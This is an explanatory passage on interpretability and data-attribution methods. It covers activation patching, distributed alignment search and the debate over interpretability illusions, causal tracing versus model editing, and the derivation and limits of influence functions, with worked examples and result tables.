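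In an interchange intervention, researchers apply an activation patch to the network and the high-level model in parallel. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the target and "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" as the source. The subject of "gave" is the second of the two names in the target and the first in the source. If we give the high-level model the target's names but the source's position, its answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Patching a part of the network that represents the position should change the network's answer in the same way. "John" is the answer to neither prompt, so a patch that only copies the source's answer, "Bob", fails the test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

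A variable may be spread over many neurons that also hold other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and others proposed in 2023, therefore learns which directions in activation space to replace. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

ĥ = A⁻¹ [ (I − D) A h_target + D A h_source ]

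The matrix A converts an activation into new coordinates, and A⁻¹ converts it back. D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while I − D does the reverse. The patched activation ĥ thus has the source's values in the chosen coordinates and the target's values everywhere else. For a single direction v of length 1, with the other coordinates at right angles to it, the formula becomes

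ĥ = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), the target activation (1, 2) and the source activation (5, 0). The target's value along v is 2.2 and the source's is 3, so the patch adds 0.8v and gives (1.48, 2.64).

DAS adjusts A by gradient descent to make the network give the answer the high-level model predicts, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on new examples. But DAS searches for any direction that produces the expected answer, and the network may not normally use the direction it finds.

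### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit is causally disconnected, since the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

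Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, where success means an output of 5:

| What we patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) / √2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the disconnected unit and the dormant unit in equal parts. The source and target differ along it by 4/√2, entirely because of the disconnected unit, so the patch adds 2 to both units. The added 2 in the dormant unit raises the output by 4. Replacing both units completely would have no effect, because the dormant unit would stay at 0.

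The same thing can happen in the hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, and an output matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, which make up the matrix's null space, therefore have no effect on the layer's output. The remaining dimensions make up its row space.

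Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in the MLP of layer 8. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP itself. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream after the layer. They tested both on names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen:

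| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

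A fall of more than 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, on average. Patching the learned MLP direction had a sizeable effect on the logit difference, but removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of that effect. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly shifted the output towards the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed the corresponding tests.

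Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and expect it in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's parameters with random matrices, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the label. They point out that a direction the network uses can have a large part in the null space, because real activations vary in ways that later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the row-space part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test for illusions would therefore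 rule out the direction that Makelov and colleagues present as correct.

This result depends on leaving the row-space part at its original length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 in their experiments. In the three-unit network, rescaling gives the hidden activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the correct direction keeps its whole effect, though according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger. The illusory direction has the same row-space part after rescaling, so it also keeps its whole effect. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the broader objection that having a null-space part isn't enough to determine whether a direction is illusory.

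The network also has a second interpretation. Let p be the sum of the first two units divided by √2, and q their difference divided by √2. Both equal x/√2 on every input, but p adds x to the output while q subtracts it. The network then computes x − x + x, and the "illusory" patch changes p but not q. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate description of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an MLP layer could contain two signals that cancel in this way, but they think it unlikely to be common because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

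The reply also questions the size of the effect in GPT-2 small. The patch switched 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure, since they have obtained an IIA of around 85% on another task. They add that the logit difference can fall a long way without changing an answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and that of the wrong name rises from 0.495 to 0.4975, the logit difference halves but the model still prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the logit difference is a lot for one component, because three such components together would reverse the answer. Both points are fair, since the patch shifts the model's preference without showing that the MLP represents the position.

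The reply's criticism is strongest for another experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by making the model return the source's answer, which is not evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

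The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The IIA rose from about 11% before the layer to 48% in the output of its attention heads, so attention adds most of the position signal. No single head in the layer had an IIA above 0%, so searching one head at a time would have missed the variable. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%, although leaving out either one lowered the IIA more than leaving out any other head.

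The reply shows that not every direction with a large null-space part should be called an "illusion". It doesn't justify the inference from a successful DAS patch to step 4, since the MLP direction still doesn't reflect what the whole layer normally does. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where nothing can bypass the patch at that position, and checking which components write to the learned direction and which read from it.

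### What a flexible alignment can fit

DAS as described above uses a linear change of coordinates. Grant and colleagues describe an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear alignment can match any high-level model to a neural network. This would make a perfect IIA uninformative unless we limit what the alignment can do.

For example, suppose a network receives two bits and must output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its first layer only copies the bits, and a later layer compares them. Now suppose we claim that the first layer already represents whether the bits differ. To test this, we choose an alignment that converts the activation (a, b) into (whether a and b differ, b), and we patch the first coordinate.

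Let the target be (0, 1) and the source (0, 0). Their new coordinates are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the patch produces (0, 1), which means "the bits match and the second is 1". Converting back gives (1, 1), and the later layer correctly outputs 0. Every other pair works too, so the IIA is 100%, yet the claim about the first layer is false. The alignment itself compares the bits, which the network does only in the later layer. Testing on new examples wouldn't expose this mistake, and every patched activation is one the network normally produces.

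Restricting the alignment to linear maps limits how much of the computation the alignment itself can perform. However, DAS can then miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, so using the restriction means assuming that the network represents the relevant variables linearly.

### Activations the network never normally produces

Step 4 also assumes that the network processes a patched activation as it would a natural one. Grant and colleagues show that patching often produces activations outside the natural range. Suppose that the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. If the source is c + (r, 0) and the target is c + (0, r), both are on the edge of the disc. Patching the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and therefore outside the disc of natural activations.

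Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce such a point for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also tested three methods: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. They compared activations using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With each method, the modified activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

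An unnatural activation can be harmless. In the three-unit network, the first and third units are equal on every input, so even the correct patch, which gives (1, 0, 5), creates a new combination. This is harmless because the difference is in a unit that doesn't affect the output. The patch that gives (3, 2, 1) also creates a new combination, but the output changes only because the patch sets the dormant unit to a value it never normally has. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. They stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change in the null space can invalidate a claim about what an individual neuron contributes, even though it doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output.

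Another of their examples has two classes, A and B, and three units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The network chooses A if any unit is active. Each class has two natural activations, and the patch adds the average difference between the classes to turn B into A:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
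| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the expected answer, but in case 1 the answer comes from unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. Anyone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the patch had revealed the normal mechanism.

The same activity can also cause a different answer in another context. Grant and colleagues give the network a third answer, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.5, the patched B of case 1 still gives A, but at 0.9 it gives C, which no natural activation would do at that value. Researchers would have to test every context to rule out such changes. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing in varied contexts and reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones.

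They also propose a penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones during DAS training. If a patch should leave the network with certain values of the high-level variables, they average natural activations that have the same values and call the result h_CL, for "counterfactual latent". The penalty for a patched activation ĥ is

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty falls as ĥ moves towards h_CL and points in the same direction. Training then minimises the usual DAS loss plus ε × L_CL, where ε sets the penalty's weight.

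In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues left out the usual loss and applied the penalty only to the directions that mattered for the answer. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The alignment trained with the penalty also worked better on classes it hadn't seen.

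The improvement on new classes was shown only on the artificial task. The penalty doesn't distinguish harmless changes from pernicious ones, and a hidden unit may still switch on even when the distance is smaller. The penalty also wouldn't detect the alignment in the two-bit example, where every patched activation was already natural.

### From finding a fact to editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about the subject of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower. If tracing locates where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at the layers where tracing measures a large effect.

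Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in groups of five and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, one layer at a time, at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

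where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

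ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain, so this result alone could understate its usefulness. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment. Even then, editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing results worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

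Defenders of localisation still have good arguments. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact. Tracing also led researchers to focus on the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Their evidence comes from short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it doesn't show that tracing gives the wrong location for the information.

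Makelov and colleagues suggest why edits work in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that a change along a single direction of the MLP's hidden activation closely reproduces a ROME edit. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was. This isn't a fault in the edit, which is meant to change the model.

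Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem outside factual recall. They studied a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen using probes. With the original edits, these heads worked much better than 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With the trained edits, the selected heads and many of the random sets did about as well as an edit that could use every head. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the edit that could use every head, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

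Those edits were optimised to produce truthful answers, while an ordinary patch uses an activation from a real prompt and is much more constrained. The experiment is therefore little evidence against patching whole heads. It does show that a comparison with random locations is fair only if each location gets an equally good edit. The selected heads had looked special largely because the original edits were poorly suited to the other heads.

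### The claim each result supports

Each of these claims holds for the tested kind of prompt:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Denoising a component restores the answer | Its clean activation is enough to restore the answer when the rest of the network starts out corrupted |
| Noising a component removes the answer | The answer depends on this activation when the rest starts out clean and no backup fully compensates |
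| The clean activation works much better than activations from unrelated sources | The component carries information that helps determine the answer |
| Patching one connection changes the answer | That connection transmits information that affects the answer |
| A DAS patch has a high IIA on new examples | Changing this subspace controls the answer as the high-level variable would |
| The subspace also separates natural prompts, known components write to it and read from it, and patched activations stay close to natural ones | The model probably uses this subspace for the variable in normal runs |
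| An edit changes the answer | The answer can be changed at this location, whether or not the information was there before |

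## Influence functions: the derivation and its assumptions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the trained model alone. The estimate relies on assumptions that hold for some simple models but not for deep networks.

### The leave-one-out effect

Let z₁ to zₙ be the training examples, L(z, θ) the loss on example z with parameters θ, and J(θ) the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

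Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise J. Without example z, it would look for the parameters θ₋z that minimise the loss on the other n − 1 examples. If f(θ) is the query, such as the logit difference on one prompt or the loss on one test image, then

leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ̂)

This definition assumes that the data alone determine the parameters, which is true if the loss has a single minimum. A network's parameters also depend on random choices, such as their starting values and the order of the examples, so the answer to the query can differ between two runs on the same data.

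A small leave-one-out effect also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from z. If the training set contains two copies of the only text that states a fact, the model can learn the fact from either, so removing one copy may change very little. This is the OR mechanism again, with texts in place of components. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives both problems, randomness and missed group effects, as reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target.

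### The derivation

We can give z a small extra weight ε, instead of removing it, and track how the minimum moves. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Each example has weight 1/n in J, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε, ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives [∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
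3. At ε = 0, the bracket reduces to the Hessian H = ∇²J(θ̂). Multiplying by its inverse gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Removal changes the weight by −1/n, so θ₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. By the chain rule, the query changes by about the product of its own gradient and this move: f(θ₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Leaving out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example, gives the influence score:

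influence score of z = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

From here on, a positive score means that removing z would raise the query. Such an example is helpful if the query is a loss, but harmful if the query is the logit difference, since the model would favour the right name more strongly without it. Sindlinger and colleagues use the same sign. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, so their scores have the opposite sign.

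### What each factor contributes

The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how z pushes on the parameters. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. If that probability is 50% for one image and 1% for a similar image, the first image's gradient is 50 times as large, so a few outliers can dominate the result.

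The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the loss on z into a change in the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. If z has the gradient (1, 1), multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (10, 0.1). The gradient is equally large in both directions, but the first parameter moves 100 times as far as the second, because changing it raises the loss on the other examples much less.

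The query gradient ∇f(θ̂) determines how much the move matters. The score of z is 10 for a query with gradient (1, 0) but only 0.1 for a query with gradient (0, 1), so the same text can be very influential for one prompt and matter little for another.

### An example by hand

Take a model that predicts the same number θ for every example, with the loss ½(z − θ)², and fit it to 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. The gradient on an example is θ − z, which is −6 for the 10, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated move after removing the 10 is

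θ₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual move is −2.

Let the query be the loss on a test value of 5, f(θ) = ½(5 − θ)². Its gradient at θ = 4 is −1, so the influence score is (−1) × 1 × (−6) = 6 and the predicted change is 6/4 = +1.5. Removing the 10 raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5, a change of +4. The predicted change has the right sign, because the 10 was pulling θ towards 5, but it is less than half the true change.

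Part of the error is in the estimated parameter change, because H still includes the curvature from the 10. The estimate therefore divides the push of 6 by four, though only three examples remain. Dividing by three gives the correct move of 2. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a closed-form approximation for a wider class of models, also using the Hessian without the removed example.

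The rest of the error comes from the curvature of the query's loss. Even with the correct parameter change of −2, the query's gradient predicts a loss change of only (−1) × (−2) = +2. The upward curvature adds another ½ × (−2)² = 2. Of the total error of 2.5, 0.5 therefore comes from the error in the parameter change and 2 from the curvature.

For the mean of n numbers, the estimated change from removing one number is 1 − 1/n of the actual change, or 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for linear regression, which depends on an example's leverage h, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. The influence estimate uses h where exact removal gives h/(1 − h), so the estimated change is 1 − h of the actual change. For a mean, every example has a leverage of 1/n. Removing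 an example with a leverage of 0.5 would move the parameters twice as far as predicted, even in a large dataset.

The next table keeps the mean at 4 and the removed value at 10 while the dataset grows:

| Examples | Predicted move | Actual move | Predicted change in query | Actual change in query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 100 | −0.06 | −0.0606 | +0.06 | +0.0624 |
| 1,000 | −0.006 | −0.006006 | +0.006 | +0.006024 |

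The query's error shrinks too, because its curvature matters less over a shorter move. But if the test value were 4, the query's gradient would be zero, so the predicted change would be 0 at every size, even though removing the 10 would still raise the loss.

A data point can also have a score of zero even though changing its value would change the result. If we add a 4 to the original data, its score is 0, because the mean is 4 with or without it. But changing that 4 to a 9 would raise the mean to 5. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) shows that the same thing happens in classifiers. As a model becomes certain of a training example's label, the example's influence goes to zero, even if changing the label would change the model's predictions.

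### How deep networks violate the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian H is positive definite, and that removing one example is a small change. Positive definite means the loss curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees that H has an inverse.

Training usually stops before a network's parameters reach a minimum. In the example above, training might have stopped with the parameter at 4.4. If we then remove the 10 and train to the end, the parameter moves by −2.4, but −0.4 of that would have happened even with all the data. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, this extra movement is roughly the same whichever example we remove, so it needn't affect comparisons between examples.

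The Hessian of a network often has no inverse, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1, has the loss ½(ab − 1)². This loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 1, its curvature is 2 across the curve and 0 along it, so the Hessian can't be inverted, because that would require dividing by 0. Before training reaches the curve, the curvature can also be negative. At a = b = 0.5, it is 0.75 in one direction and −0.25 in another, and dividing by the negative value reverses the predicted parameter change in that direction.

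Large networks have many more such directions and many separate minima. Retraining from new starting values can end at a different minimum, but the derivation applies only to the one near θ̂.

Removing an example may also not be a small change, especially if the loss has corners. Koh and Liang tested this with a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss falls in a straight line until an example is safely on the right side of the boundary and is then zero. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner. Influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.95. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a similar corner.

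### Damping and the Gauss–Newton Hessian

Researchers usually replace H with a matrix that has an inverse. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, split the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R, where

G = average over the training examples of DᵀCD

R = average over the training examples of Σₖ gₖ ∇²uₖ

Here uₖ is the network's k-th output, and D contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. C contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and gₖ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to uₖ. G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, includes the curvature of the loss function but treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), G never has negative curvature.

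It can still have zero curvature, so researchers also add a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping:

damped influence score = ∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ now stands for the parameters at the point where training stopped. These are the curvatures of the tiny network at a = b = 0.5, with λ = 0.1:

| Direction | H | G | G + λI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b rise together | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
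| a rises as b falls | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column is safe to invert, but it differs considerably from the true curvature. Dropping R loses nothing if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the model fits every training example so well that each gₖ is zero. For instance, G equals H at a = b = 1. Language models generally can't fit their training text this well, because several words could often come next. Hong and colleagues warn that R may then contain useful curvature.

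Damping mostly affects flat directions. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 1 falls from 1 to 0.99, while the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99. An example that pushes the parameters mainly along flat directions can therefore fall in the ranking as λ rises. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show that damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so the score no longer estimates the ordinary leave-one-out effect.

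The combination has become standard practice, according to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026). One attraction is that, for common losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which researchers could already approximate quickly.

### Koh and Liang's tests and applications

Koh and Liang also tested their method on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had not reached a minimum and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they set λ to 0.01. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, continuing training from the existing parameters each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

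They then tried several applications:

- **Finding the cause of errors.** They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the four who remained had been readmitted, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, these four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.
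- **Finding wrong labels.** They reversed 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails with the most influence on their own loss found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss.
- **Attacking a model.** They made invisible changes to the training images of a classifier for dogs and fish. Changing one image was enough to reverse the prediction on 335 of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and changing ten reversed all but one.

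The first two applications used logistic regression, and the third retrained only the last layer of a large network, which is equivalent to logistic regression. These results are good evidence for influence functions where the loss has a single minimum. The evidence for deep networks came from the small convolutional network.

### Are influence functions fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with a small network trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also considerably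 less accurate in networks with eight layers.

They found a similar decline in larger image classifiers. These are the rank correlations for the 40 most influential training images, using the test image with the highest loss and networks trained with weight decay:

| Network, from shallow to deep | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
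| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlation also varied by test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small network. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 reached a correlation of 0.69 without it.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width, but they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its parameters. With the earlier layers fixed, the loss as a function of those parameters has no separate minima, so this may have hidden the effect of depth. Their larger networks still did poorly.

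Their criticism of the tests is more convincing. They found a rank correlation of 0.85 both when the predicted changes followed the real ones closely and when they clearly didn't. Retraining can also be a poor standard of comparison. When they continued training a network on MNIST, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

The problem gets worse as the dataset grows, because removing one example has a smaller effect. Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. But when they trained the same network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of a single training image, so the low correlations don't show whether the influence scores were wrong.

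Bae and colleagues found no strong link with depth either, but confirmed the poor match with retraining. They removed random examples from MNIST and retrained five kinds of network from scratch. The rank correlations between the influence scores and the retraining results ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. Random examples are a harder test than the most influential ones, for which Basu and colleagues had found the best results. But the scores closely matched the results of a more restricted form of retraining, and Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch.

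More recent evidence suggests that the weak point is the Hessian formula rather than the extrapolation from a small change in weight. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative of the query with respect to each example's weight by going back through every step of training, which requires neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. When they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. However, they kept the starting values and the order of the data fixed, which removes the randomness that had affected earlier tests. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights.

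## Which retraining question an influence score answers

Tests of influence functions disagree partly because researchers retrain in different ways. A network's parameters depend on more than its data, so the question of what the model would do if it hadn't been trained on an example has several answers.

### Four ways to leave out an example

A model predicts ax₁ + bx₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its two training examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with target 2. Only a = 2, b = 0 fits both examples, so training to convergence always gives these values. The query is the model's output for inputs (1, 0), which equals a.

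Now remove the second example. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits the example that is left, and gradient descent goes to the nearest such pair. The effect of the removal therefore depends on the starting point:

| How we retrain | Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Change in query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the trained parameters | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Repeat the original run | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
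| Train from scratch with a new start | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Average over many random starts | centred on (0, 0) | (1, 1) on average | −1 |

All four numbers are correct answers to different questions. The influence score is 0 because the trained model fits the second example exactly and the gradient on it is zero. This matches the result of continuing training from the trained parameters, but none of the other results.

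### Five gaps between retraining and the estimate

Bae and colleagues start with retraining from scratch and turn it into the influence estimate by changing one thing at a time. Here, θˢ denotes the parameters when the original training stopped.

1. Start from θˢ instead of the original starting values (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise movement away from θˢ, which is the effect of damping (the proximity gap).
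3. Replace the training loss with one that θˢ already minimises, so that the parameters don't move merely because training continues (the non-convergence gap).
4. Extrapolate from a tiny change in the example's weight (the linearisation error).
5. Approximate the calculation with the inverse Hessian (the solver error).

The first three steps change the question, so Bae and colleagues call the resulting differences gaps. The last two only make the answer less accurate. Stopping after step 3 gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example z, it is the θ that minimises

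(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. If u is the new output on example i and uˢ the old one, Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ = Lᵢ(u) − Lᵢ(uˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(uˢ) · (u − uˢ)

which measures how far the loss at u lies above its tangent at uˢ. With the squared error ½(u − y)², this works out as ½(u − uˢ)², so the target y disappears. With cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones. Either way, the term holds the model to its earlier predictions, including the wrong ones.

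The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which counteracts the effect of training on z. The third penalises changes to the parameters themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the model would stay at θˢ if no example were removed.

As an example, take the model that predicts one number for every example, and fit it to 1,000 numbers with a mean of 4. Suppose that training stops early, at 4.4, and that we then remove a 10. With λ = 0, the changes are:

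| Calculation | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|
| Remove the 10 and train to the end | −0.4060 |
| PBRF | −0.005606 |
| Influence estimate | −0.005600 |

The PBRF leaves out the −0.4 that comes from finishing the training, and the influence estimate comes very close to the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues measured the gaps in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The three gaps made up most of the mismatch on every task, and in most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained for only 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

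In the MNIST test that showed the poor match with retraining from scratch, they also compared the estimates with continued training and with the PBRF, removing a different random image in each of 20 repetitions. Their retraining from scratch reused the original starting values. These are the rank correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | From scratch | From trained parameters | PBRF |
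|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
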